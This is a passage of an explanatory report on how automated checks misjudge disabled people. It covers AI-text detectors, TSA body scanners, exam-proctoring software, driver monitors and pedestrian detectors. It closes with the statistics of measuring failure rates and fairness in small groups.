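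Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more people in danger. It may be better to make false alarms less harmful. If a chatbot wrongly flags a message, it does little harm by giving a helpline number, asking what the person meant and then answering the question. Ending the conversation or alerting someone else could teach disabled users to avoid describing their lives.

### How detectors of AI-written text work

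Schools, universities and publishers use software to estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Many detectors measure how predictable the text is, usually by its perplexity, because language models tend to choose likely words. If a language model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the sentences vary in length and structure. Others learn signs of AI writing from labelled examples.

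A writer who denies using AI has only the detector's score to dispute, because a detector cannot produce an original source as evidence the way a plagiarism checker can.

### Accusations against neurodivergent writers

Since at least 2023, autistic and other neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from most, have reported being falsely accused of using AI to write. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic was the reason. An autistic student blamed her own "formulaic" prose.

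An accusation of AI use against Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, led to a court ruling. Newby has language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In 2024 he wrote an essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme for disabled students. Newsday reports that the detector Turnitin rated the essay 100% AI-generated and his professor gave it a zero. Two other detectors classified the essay as human-written.

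In January 2026 a judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. According to *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a summary by the law firm LCW, the university had not properly considered the evidence in Newby's favour and had broken its own rules. The same official had decided both the case and the appeal. The judgment does not establish that Turnitin is biased against disabled students. The family spent a six-figure sum on the lawsuit, which few students could afford.

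A University of Michigan student with an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder sued in February 2026, saying staff could have mistaken "disability-related writing traits" for signs of AI. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that in July a judge refused to let the student sue anonymously. The student now has to attach their name to a public record of the accusation and their mental health. The court has not decided whether the student was wrongly accused, and the accusation may have come from instructors' own reading rather than a detector.

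### What researchers have measured

In the most direct test, Chambers and Kelley ran an AI-text detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with a similar style. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums as AI-written and 1.5% of the others. Because the detector flagged short posts more often, they repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words, and the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

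After adjusting for features such as sentence length, posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged, though most autistic writers in the test were not flagged. Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in both groups, or slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, so the results don't support the popular explanation that autistic people write more predictably.

The test has several limitations. Nobody verified who was autistic. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this hides part of the true difference, which is reasonable, since autistic people also post in general forums. But the two groups wrote about different subjects, which could have raised or lowered the scores. The detector was also old. OpenAI released it in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. Finally, the test used Reddit posts, which are unlike essays.

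People often compare neurodivergent writers with second-language writers. Earlier research found that several detectors flagged second-language writers' English more often than native speakers', and attributed this to their smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. The finding may not apply to neurodivergent people, and a newer study suggests that even for second-language writers it depends heavily on the detector.

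*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by second-language writers and on versions corrected by professional editors. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote themselves, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
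|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The editing made the English more fluent without changing the author or the content. It more than halved MAGE's errors but increased Fast-DetectGPT's. This suggests that simple or awkward English is not the general cause of false flags, because if it were, the editing should have reduced errors for every detector.

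RoBERTa in this table appears to be the OpenAI detector that Chambers and Kelley used, or a closely related one. It flagged fewer than 2% of Reddit posts and 93% of academic manuscripts. The type of writing evidently affects its results far more than which of the two groups of Reddit users wrote the post.

Results for one group of writers are therefore weak evidence about another. Dyslexia may produce unusual spellings, which make a text less predictable, while software that suggests the next word may make it more predictable. An autistic writer might repeat set phrases or invent new ones. The detector a school uses needs to be tested separately for each group, on the kind of text the school checks.

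### Low error rates and AI used as an aid

Commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often than most of the 13 detectors in that study did. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts (0.02%), according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero also rarely flagged essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, provided that "mixed" results were not counted as AI. Counting them made false flags much more common.

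Neither result gives a rate for disabled writers. If 1% of writers had a false flag rate of 1% and everyone else had a rate of 0.01%, the overall rate would still be only 0.02%. A student in the first group who submitted 40 essays would have a one in three chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. There is no evidence that such a group exists, but no one could detect it from the published averages.

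A more common problem may be that detectors flag people who use AI for help, not to cheat. Someone with dyslexia might ask a chatbot to correct their spelling, and someone who finds typing painful might have it tidy up dictated notes. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts lightly edited by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags may be accurate, since AI did change the text, but it is a mistake to treat them as proof of dishonesty, just as it is a mistake to assume that a customer who speaks through a synthetic voice is dishonest.

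In the same study, over 96% of the AI rewrites that the detectors had flagged went undetected after further processing to make the text look human. A student who openly uses an editing aid can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to deceive.

Schools can reduce this risk by saying in advance which AI help they allow and recording permission for a disabled student's usual tools. Giving up detectors would not end false accusations, because teachers also rely on their own impressions. Newby's professor wrote that the essay lacked the voice of "any college student". Chambers and Kelley note that people are no better than software at recognising AI text, and that one admissions officer's list of warning signs closely resembled descriptions of autistic storytelling. Drafts, notes and a document's editing history are better evidence, although a student who dictates whole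 paragraphs may have few of them.

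## Scanners and cameras that flag unusual bodies or movement

Airport scanners, exam-proctoring software and driver monitors compare a person's body or movements with an expected pattern and treat a mismatch as a possible danger. Pedestrian detectors in self-driving cars also rely on a pattern, but they may not recognise that someone who doesn't fit it is a person.

Some of these systems cause trouble for disabled people even when they detect correctly. An airport scanner that marks a prosthetic leg has correctly detected an object under the passenger's clothes. A more accurate scanner would mark it too, so any improvement has to come from what staff do next. By contrast, a car that fails to recognise a wheelchair user has made a detection error, which better conduct by staff can't fix. Exam software can correctly detect that a student looked away but attribute it to the wrong cause.

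### Body scanners at airports

At US airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses scanners that look for metallic and non-metallic objects under clothing. The passenger stands with both arms raised, and software marks any suspicious area on a generic outline of a body. An officer may then pat down that area and test for traces of explosives. The outline means officers don't see an image of the passenger's own body, but it shows only where an object is, so a mark on the lower leg could mean a prosthesis or a weapon.

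The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these searches in *Aviation Security* (2022). Officers at the four airports it visited said that passengers with prostheses or certain medical conditions may need extra screening. Lead officers at one airport said that anything that differs from the algorithm's standard registers as a potential threat.

Some passengers cannot use the scanner because they cannot stand or raise their arms, which amounts to a capture failure. TSA's main alternative is a walk-through metal detector, but a wheelchair user may not be able to use that either. Two disability organisations told GAO that wheelchair users who cannot use the scanner must have a pat-down, sometimes after a long wait for an officer of the same gender.

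GAO could not establish how often any of this happens because TSA did not collect data across all airports on scanner alarms, pat-downs, the characteristics of the passengers searched, or how long disabled passengers waited. TSA cited limited resources, privacy, and doubts about data reliability, although officials at two of the airports thought collecting some of this data would be feasible.

Complaints give a rough idea of where passengers have problems. From 2016 to 2021, TSA received 34,542 complaints alleging discrimination. The table shows the six most common grounds in 2019, the last full year before the pandemic.

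| Ground of complaint | Complaints in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Racial profiling or discrimination | 1,175 |
| Medically necessary medication and supplies | 939 |
| Wheelchair or scooter | 745 |
| Other mobility disability | 678 |
| Diabetes | 510 |
| Sex or gender, excluding transgender | 505 |

The four grounds related to disability or a medical condition add up to 2,872 complaints. The categories do not show what went wrong, so a complaint about a wheelchair could concern an alarm, a rough search or a long wait. TSA also could not determine from its systems how many complaints had merit.

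Most people who have a problem with airport screening probably never complain. GAO cites a 2015 survey of transgender Americans in which about 6,300 people, or 43% of those who had recently been through airport security, said they had a problem there. TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers in the following year. No similar comparison exists for disabled passengers, but they use the same complaints system.

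TSA has since improved the scanners' software and finished installing the new algorithm at about 340 airports in June 2023, according to GAO's follow-up. At about 20 selected airports, about 27% of passengers received a pat-down after the change, compared with about 52% in the 2022 fiscal year. The figures are not broken down by disability. Software that no longer flags baggy clothes as weapons will spare many people a search, but it will probably still flag a prosthesis. As of the follow-up's latest updates, in October 2023, three of GAO's four recommendations were still open, including those on collecting data and testing for discrimination.

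### How TSA treats a device it has found

Officers may also search a passenger when the scanner has not raised an alarm. TSA's procedure says that a prosthesis, cast, sling or support brace in a standard lane is "subject to additional screening", and does not mention an alarm. Officers may inspect the device, pass a hand-held metal detector over it, and test it and the passenger's hands for explosives. In the lanes for PreCheck, a programme for travellers who have passed a background check, these devices need extra screening only if they set off an alarm. If one does, the passenger pats down the device, and officers test the passenger's hands and use the hand-held detector.

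Ostomy pouches, which collect waste through an opening in the abdomen, are screened more gently in both kinds of lane. TSA's *Ostomies, Medical Ports, Catheters* tells passengers that they do not have to remove or expose the pouch. If it needs extra screening, passengers pat it down themselves over their clothes and an officer tests their hands for explosives, which resolves the alarm without a stranger having to touch the pouch. Officers may also pat down other parts of the body.

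PreCheck could spare a frequent flyer with a prosthetic leg many searches. Congress made it free for some disabled veterans in the *VETS Safe Travel Act* (2025). To qualify, veterans need a disability connected to their military service, such as the loss of a limb, paralysis or permanent blindness, and must use a wheelchair, prosthetic limb or other mobility aid because of it. They must also pass the usual background check. The benefit is now available, but MyAirForceBenefits' *Veterans may be eligible for TSA PreCheck at no cost* (2026) mentions only wheelchairs and prosthetic limbs issued by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under that wording, a blind veteran who uses a white cane might not qualify, although the law appears to cover them.

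The law does not help a civilian who lost a leg to diabetes, who has to pay for PreCheck. Even for the people it helps, the benefit is smaller if the scanner still sounds an alarm each time. Travel advice from 2026 suggests that hand searches remain routine. In Fodor's *How to Navigate TSA Screening With Medical Devices, Implants, and Disabilities*, Alanna Flax-Clark, an equestrian who uses a wheelchair and needs a pat-down, calls screening "never a fast process".

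TSA officers can also refer people for extra screening because of their behavior. Some officers look for signs of bad intent, including changes in breathing and how a person swallows. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network told GAO that this could affect autistic passengers, who may fidget or avoid eye contact. An officer may observe the fidgeting correctly but wrongly infer bad intent from it. GAO had found earlier that the available evidence did not show that such signs identify dangerous passengers.

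TSA largely stopped referring passengers because of their behaviour after it ended its dedicated behaviour detection programme in 2017. Referrals fell from 13,187 in 2016 to 506 in 2018. Nobody knows how many of the people referred were autistic, but the change must have spared some autistic people a search.

### Software that watches students during exams

Universities use proctoring software to discourage cheating when students take exams at home. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements: a person watches live, a person reviews a recording afterwards, or software flags suspicious events for a person to check. The software commonly tracks eye movements, detects faces and objects, and analyses a log of computer activity.

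The Washington Post reports that the exam-monitoring software Proctorio flags "abnormal" head and mouse movements, wandering eyes, and unusual amounts of clicking, scrolling or typing. It can also flag students who finish too quickly or too slowly, or who have another person's face in view. A disability could explain any of these. A blind student has no reason to keep looking at the screen, someone with a tremor may move the mouse erratically, and a student with limited hand use may need an assistant in the room.

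Extra time, one of the most common exam adjustments, gives monitoring software more time to flag a student. Suppose the software wrongly flags students at random, on average once every ten exam hours. The chance of at least one false flag is 18% in a two-hour exam and 26% for a student who gets three hours. If that student also has tics that triple the rate of false flags, the chance rises to 59%.

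Reports from students fit these expectations, though none gives an error rate. Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests* reports that students at Miami University in Ohio said Proctorio often flagged people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Kwapisz and colleagues cite a magazine report of a student whom the software ejected from a test for using a zoom function. They also list fidgeting and stimming (repetitive movements that many autistic people make to calm themselves) among the behaviours that have led to false suspicion.

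Proctorio rejects such criticism as opinion unsupported by research and says that staff can adjust its settings for each student. It cites a nursing lecturer's observation that students with ADHD concentrated better and scored higher when they could choose where to take exams. That is an advantage of exams at home, and some disabled students may prefer them for it. But the observation doesn't cover how often these students were wrongly flagged, which can increase even when their marks improve.

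There is less evidence about tics than about ADHD. In *Myths About Remote Proctoring Accessibility*, the proctoring company SmarterServices says that when a student has a chronic tic disorder, its system never interrupts the exam because of repeated movements. It also says that the instructor who reviews a flag sees a note of the student's adjustments but not the diagnosis. This is sensible, but it depends on the instructor reading the note and knowing what it implies.

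Worrying about being flagged can affect students who never are. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 American students who had official exam adjustments. Twelve reported anxiety or stress during exams in general, and many said the monitoring made it worse. One said that "when you're being watched, you can't breathe". Anxious students worried that the software would misread their behaviour, so they monitored their own movements instead of thinking about the questions. Anxiety can also increase the fidgeting that the software is designed to detect. The interviews cannot show how common this is, and most of the students came from a paid research panel.

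### Breaks and assistive technology during exams

Human proctors can cause the same problems as software. Courtney Bergan, who has low vision, post-traumatic stress disorder and a connective tissue disorder, had approval to use the toilet, eat and take medication between sections of the American law school admission test. The remote proctor refused the toilet break and told Bergan to stay in view of the camera while taking the medication, according to Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage*. Better gaze tracking would not have prevented this, because the proctor needed to know about the approved breaks and honour them.

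A university has to decide how much supervision it can give up. The University of Wisconsin–Madison warns staff that Honorlock, another proctoring product, cannot monitor a student during a toilet break, and says it knows of no remote method that can. It also warns that Honorlock's restrictions on other software may conflict with assistive technology, and advises staff to write down what each student may use. Splitting an exam into sections and not letting students return to earlier questions would make an unsupervised break less useful for cheating.

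Blind candidates can face a more basic obstacle if the testing software doesn't work with their screen reader. In August 2024, three blind people and the National Federation of the Blind settled with the California Department of Insurance and the testing company PSI over the state's insurance licence exam, according to Disability Rights Advocates' *Settlement Agreement Improves Accessibility for Blind Test-Takers* (2024). PSI is to develop online tests that allow screen readers and train its proctors, Braille Monitor (2024) reports. Blind candidates will also have the same choice of appointments as everyone else. The settlement sets no precedent for other testing companies.

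### What the courts decided

A student who challenges a flag in court may never get a ruling on whether the software was wrong. Christelle Mazile, a pharmacy student with ADHD and anxiety, had to resit three exams remotely in 2020. ExamSoft's software recorded the exams, and an AI system reviewed the footage. ExamSoft flagged Mazile for cheating, and Larkin University in Florida expelled her. Mazile, who is African American, alleged racial and disability discrimination and said the university had refused to investigate it or let her resit the exams again.

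In *Mazile v. Larkin University Corp*, a federal court sent the claims against ExamSoft to private arbitration because Mazile had ticked a box accepting the company's terms before the exam. The judge acknowledged that she had little choice, since she had spent over $135,000 on the degree and would not have graduated if she had refused. The court also dismissed the claims against the university because, according to Law360's *AI Discrimination Claims by Expelled Student Must Be Arbitrated, Judge Says* (2024), Mazile had not shown that her discrimination claims could succeed. The court did not examine the recording or test the software.

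Another student, Aaron Ogletree, did win a case against a proctoring practice, but on privacy grounds. Cleveland State University required him to show his room to a webcam before a chemistry test. In August 2022 a federal judge agreed that the scan violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, Connecticut Public (2022) reported. The reasoning could help a disabled student who does not want to show medication or medical equipment on camera. It would not have helped Mazile, because that protection restricts the state and Larkin is a private university.

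For students, the most useful safeguard is a fair review before any penalty. As with detectors of AI-written text, a flag may give staff reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. A reviewer who knows that a student has tics can discount the head movements and look for other evidence, such as notes on the desk.

### Driver monitors

The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires similar checks on drivers. New cars, vans, lorries and buses have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. Manufacturers can infer drowsiness from how someone steers. The distraction warning depends on where the driver is looking, and at 50 km/h or more it must go off when the driver looks down for more than about 3.5 seconds.

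Camera systems often estimate drowsiness from the share of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed. This measure depends on the height-to-width ratio that the software uses for a fully open eye. If that ratio is 0.33, and a driver with a drooping eyelid has a ratio of 0.10 when wide awake, the software would measure the eye as 70% closed. A slight squint in sunlight, to 0.06, would take it past the 80% limit. If the software instead used the driver's normal ratio, the squint would count as only 40% closed.

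A system that learns each driver's normal eye opening may record half-closed eyes as normal if the driver sets off exhausted, and then fail to warn them. Storing measurements from several earlier trips would be safer, but it means keeping data about the driver's face.

Gaze is harder to correct for. A prosthetic eye usually moves less than a natural one, so software that averages the two eyes may misjudge where the driver is looking. Tracking only the natural eye would solve this. Nystagmus, or involuntary eye movement, could make the estimated gaze jump even when the driver is attending to the road. Averaging over a longer period might help, but it would delay warnings to drivers who are distracted.

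No published study appears to have tested driver monitors on people with any of these conditions. The nearest evidence is the study of facial paralysis by Feng and colleagues, in which an ordinary landmark model misplaced the eye landmarks in more than a quarter of patients. Its error rate does not apply to driver monitors, because the study used patients' faces outside a car and some monitors use infrared cameras and more than one cue.

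A false warning usually only irritates a private driver, but constant beeping is distracting. Many cars let the driver switch off the warning for the current trip. Someone who does this on every journey won't be warned when they really are tired. False alerts are more serious for a lorry driver whose employer receives them. That driver may need a way to have their normal eye position recorded before anyone treats an alert as misconduct.

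### Whether a car recognises a wheelchair user

The best-known warning about pedestrian detection comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto. She tested a model for self-driving vehicles with images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. According to *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, the model did not recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her.

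Treviranus has said that the result got worse after developers trained the models on more images of people in wheelchairs, because the models then drove on with greater confidence. Perhaps most wheelchair users in the new images faced the way they were travelling, which would have strengthened an expectation that did not apply to her friend. This is one person's account of a simulation from several years ago, so it is weak evidence about the cars now on the road, but it shows why adding images of typical wheelchair users to the training data may not be enough.

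Researchers have since measured pedestrian detectors in more detail, but mostly for other differences between people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight detectors by pedestrians' gender, age and skin tone, in different light and weather. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, come closer to the question by examining posture and hidden body parts. They tested five detectors designed for pedestrians and three general-purpose ones on street images, and compared groups with a measure called the equal opportunity difference:

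equal opportunity difference = share of one group detected − share of another group detected

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding joints in a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Wheels, armrests or a bag on the lap can hide a wheelchair user's legs, so detectors may miss wheelchair users more often. But neither study reports a detection rate for wheelchair users, and a wheelchair might make a person easier to detect if the training images included enough wheelchairs.

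Of the detectors tested, Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest pedestrians overall and had the smallest differences between groups, so in this test a manufacturer would not have had to trade accuracy for fairness.

A car can avoid hitting a wheelchair user without identifying them correctly, because radar or laser sensors can detect that something solid is in the way and the car can brake for it. Braking this way leads to some needless stops for drifting rubbish, and sudden braking can cause a crash from behind. Slowing down early for anything unidentified near a crossing reduces both risks. The car still needs to predict where the person will go next, and it may predict the opposite direction for someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair.

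## How to measure failures in small and varied groups

Companies and laboratories usually publish one error rate for all users of a check. That rate can stay low even when the check turns away much of a small group. Imagine a service with 100,000 genuine users, 1,000 of whom have a condition that the check handles badly.

| Users | Number | Rejected | False rejection rate | Share of all rejections |
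|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 29% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 990 | 1% | 71% |
| All users | 100,000 | 1,390 | 1.39% | 100% |

The overall rate of 1.39% is close to the 1% that most people experience. Even if the check rejected all 1,000 people with the condition, the overall rate would be only 1.99%. To find the problem, a tester has to measure the group's rate separately. The tester usually has to recruit members of the group on purpose, since a random sample of 100 users would contain about one of them.

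### How many people a test needs

A test in which nobody fails does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n people all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if this chance is below 5%, which gives a simple approximation:

upper 95% limit with no failures ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 60 people all pass, the tester can rule out failure rates above 5%, but the true rate could still be 4%. To rule out rates above 1%, about 300 people would all have to pass.

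Comparing two groups takes more people, because chance affects both results. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from choosing at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups are really the same, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size (called 80% power).

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | People needed in each group |
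|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 10% | about 100 |
| 1% | 20% | about 40 |

A small study can reveal a severe barrier but cannot rule out a moderate one. If a check rejects 40% of a group, the chance that ten members all pass is only 0.6%. If large tests have already established a 1% rejection rate for everyone else, about 110 people from the smaller group are enough to detect a 5% rate.

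*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that testers who ignore sampling error mistake chance variation for bias and overlook real differences.

### Why ten attempts are not ten people

Laboratories often ask each participant to try a check several times, in different lighting and poses. The extra attempts are useful, but they reveal less than the same number of attempts by different people. Someone who cannot blink will fail a blink test all ten times. A common correction is:

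effective sample size = total attempts ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If 25 people make ten attempts each, the 250 attempts give as much information as one attempt each from 250 people when r is 0, about 45 people when r is 0.5, and 25 people when r is 1. If nobody fails, a tester who counts attempts would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.2%, while one who counts people would put it at 12%.

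The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to allow for this by bootstrapping. Software draws a new panel at random from the real participants, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws from each person's attempts and recalculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on who happened to take part.

Bootstrapping works badly when failures are rare. If nobody failed, every redrawn panel also has no failures, so the estimated range is zero to zero even though the true failure rate may be higher. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that bootstrap ranges were too narrow when false rejection rates were close to zero. Another method, the Wilson interval, was reliable when adjusted for repeated use of the same people. The FIDO Alliance's rules use a version of the 3 ÷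 n formula when there are no errors, and for false rejections they count people rather than attempts.

### Reading the Madrid experiment

A rare experiment with disabled participants shows why these calculations matter. Blanco-Gonzalo, Lunerti and colleagues (2018), in *Biometrics*, asked 41 people to withdraw money from a pretend cash machine by identifying themselves on a phone. Twenty-one came through a rehabilitation centre in Madrid, and the other 20 had no known disability. Participants tried face, voice and fingerprint recognition, a PIN and a drawn pattern, then returned at least a week later to repeat every method except fingerprint recognition.

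The table shows how often the software failed to match people with their own stored voice or face.

| Group | People | Voice, first visit | Voice, second visit | Face, first visit | Face, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or arm disability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Leg disability | 11 | 0% | 22% | 24% | 42% |
| Visual disability | 2 | 0% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Cognitive or learning difficulty | 17 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 31% |
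| No known disability | 20 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 25% |

The 50% voice error rate among people with a visual disability comes from a group of two people, one of whom the software failed to match. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%, so the result is compatible with almost any error rate.

The groups also overlap, since the 21 disabled participants are counted 35 times in the table. A blind person with a leg disability who failed the voice match would raise the failure rate in two rows. None of the 17 people with cognitive or learning difficulties failed it, so all the failures must have come from the other four.

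The 80% face error rate is no more reliable, because it comes from only two people. The software compared each person's selfie with five stored pictures, making ten comparisons, of which eight presumably failed. The software was also basic, and participants got no feedback while taking their selfies. Because it failed to match even people without a disability about a quarter of the time, the face results are weak evidence about current products.

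The comparison group is one of the experiment's strengths, because without it the PIN errors at the second visit might have seemed to be an effect of disability. People with cognitive or learning difficulties got 48% of their PIN entries wrong and people without such difficulties got 53% wrong, as many participants had forgotten their PIN.

Watching people use the phone was more informative than the error rates. Most of the mistakes in the voice test happened because participants had to hold down an on-screen button while reading a sentence aloud. A designer can act on that finding without knowing exactly how common the problem is. Blanco-Gonzalo and colleagues caution that their results "cannot be trusted to a very high degree" because of the small sample.

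### What a laboratory certificate leaves out

Certification tests are more formal, but the published results contain less detail. FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's Dynamic Liveness, which combines a liveness test with face matching. The certificate lists a false rejection rate of 0.14%. The software accepted 0.021% of ordinary impostors and none of the attacks with fakes such as masks. The certificate does not give the number of participants or separate results for any group, including people with facial differences.

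iProov (2024) said the laboratory ran at least 10,000 tests, which does not reveal how many people took part. A rate of 0.14% could be one rejection in about 700 genuine transactions, or 70 people making ten each. Even if 1% of the population had a facial difference, a random panel of 70 would include nobody with one about half the time.

The certificate is for the lower of two levels, Level 1, which requires only 25 participants. The FIDO Alliance's rules set quotas for age, gender and skin tone but not for disability. They also call for participants who are motivated and familiar with the product, but a bank's new customer may be using it for the first time.

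To pass, a product must have an upper limit for false rejections below 7% at 80% confidence. At that confidence level the formula becomes 1.61 ÷ n, so a test of 25 people with no rejections gives a limit of 6.4%, which passes. At the more usual 95% level, the same result would give a limit of about 12%.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a false rejection rate of 4.40% for another face product, made by Candour. iProov's product has a lower overall rate, but it could still reject someone with facial paralysis more often than Candour's. Neither listing gives a separate rate for people with facial paralysis, so the listings can't show which product such a person should prefer.

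Companies can pay for a more detailed, optional test under FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). It must include at least 245 people, and the false rejection rate must be below 6% for each of three age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone. Participants can give their gender as "Other", but laboratories do not analyse that group because it is too small. The company, the laboratory and FIDO Alliance can agree to test other characteristics, which could include disability, although the examples in the rules are eye colour and spoken language.

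The rules on capture failures could also disadvantage people with unusual faces. Failing to capture a mask does not count as an error, because the attacker did not get in, while failing to capture a genuine participant in any attempt counts as a false rejection. Both rules are sensible, but a developer could improve the attack results by making the software refuse unusual faces, and the false rejection rate would rise only if the panel included people with such faces.

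### People who disappear from the results

Some people are excluded before testers count errors. In FIDO Alliance's tests of phone-unlocking products, a participant fails to enrol if the software cannot create a stored record of them after three tries. The laboratory then recruits an extra person. The Pixel 9 owner who could not raise their chin as instructed would therefore have no effect on the false rejection rate. Identity-verification tests are better in this respect because they enrol people by taking the portrait from a document, so someone whose selfie fails is still counted.

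In the Madrid experiment, 40% of the voice samples taken at the first visit from people with hand or arm disabilities were too poor to use. The 0% error rate that Blanco-Gonzalo and colleagues calculated for this group also excludes these samples and people who could not finish. They disclose the exclusions and report poor samples separately, but a reader who looks only at the error rates would think that voice recognition worked perfectly for this group.

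A hypothetical test of 100 people with facial differences shows how large the effect can be:

- The camera never obtains a usable picture of 15 people.
- Another 10 give up partway.
- The software reaches a decision on the remaining 75 and rejects 3 of them.

The published false rejection rate could be 4% even though 28 of the 100 people did not get through. Ten of those 28 gave up, and some of them might have passed if they had continued. The failure rate is 18% if all 10 would have passed and 28% if none would have. Publishing both figures is more honest than leaving out the people who gave up.

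Other people never start the check. Another 30 people showed interest in the Madrid experiment but declined to take part because they did not trust the technology. A bank's records also don't show when a customer hears that the app requires a blink and goes to a branch instead.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), the international standard for comparing biometric performance across groups, already gives testers a framework for measuring failures to enrol, failures to capture an image and transaction times, as well as recognition errors.

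### Measures of fairness

A tester who has an error rate for each group can compare the rates in several ways. In an ISO/IEC example, one group has an error rate of 10% and another has 20%, so the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The difference and the ratio can rank products in opposite orders, as two invented products show.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Largest difference | Worst rate ÷ geometric mean |
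|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 2.5 |
| Product 2 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 1.6 |

The last column uses the geometric mean, which for three groups is the cube root of their rates multiplied together. A value of 1 means all the groups have the same rate. Product 2 is fairer by this measure, although it is far worse for every group. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST recognised that very low error rates are hard to compare, but still considered this measure the leading candidate.

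The measure is particularly unsuitable for small groups. If any group has no failures, the geometric mean is zero and the measure cannot be calculated. A group of 20 people with a true failure rate of 5% will have no failures 36% of the time.

Researchers have proposed other single scores, including one based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the ISO/IEC standard calls for differences and ratios for each group but does not prescribe one overall score. Reporting results by group suits disability because a single score would not show which group is affected.

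*On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) calls a system fair if it accepts the same share of genuine comparisons from every group. But a system could meet this definition even if it never obtained a usable fingerprint from half the members of one group.

Strict limits on ratios of error rates are hard to check. *Position* (2026) summarises NIST's guidelines as requiring that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If the overall rate is 1%, the limit is 1.25%. Under the formula for comparing two groups, a study would need about 28,000 people in each to tell these rates apart, and no laboratory could recruit that many people with a rare condition.

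Some auditors instead test whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Fatima and colleagues called a product inequitable if any group's false rejection rate fell outside a margin around the product's overall rate. The best product had an overall rate of 10.5% and a margin of 4.5 percentage points either side, and every group's rate fell within that range. Another product falsely rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones at rates above its margin.

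This is a sound way to avoid false alarms, but "equitable" here means only that the study found no clear difference. The margin depends heavily on group size. Adding a small group of disabled people would probably widen the margin for everyone, making it easier for a product to pass.

A safer rule would set a maximum acceptable failure rate and require the upper confidence limit for each group to fall below it. A company with too few participants would then fail the test and have a reason to recruit more. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) supports the general idea, reporting that fairness measures built on statistical tests can encourage developers to collect more data.

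### Diagnosis or function

A single group called "disabled" is too broad. If 10% of its members cannot blink and always fail, while the rest fail 1% of the time, the group's failure rate is 10.9%, which describes neither set of people. But dividing participants too finely can produce groups of only two people, and testing many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten unrelated comparisons, each with a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

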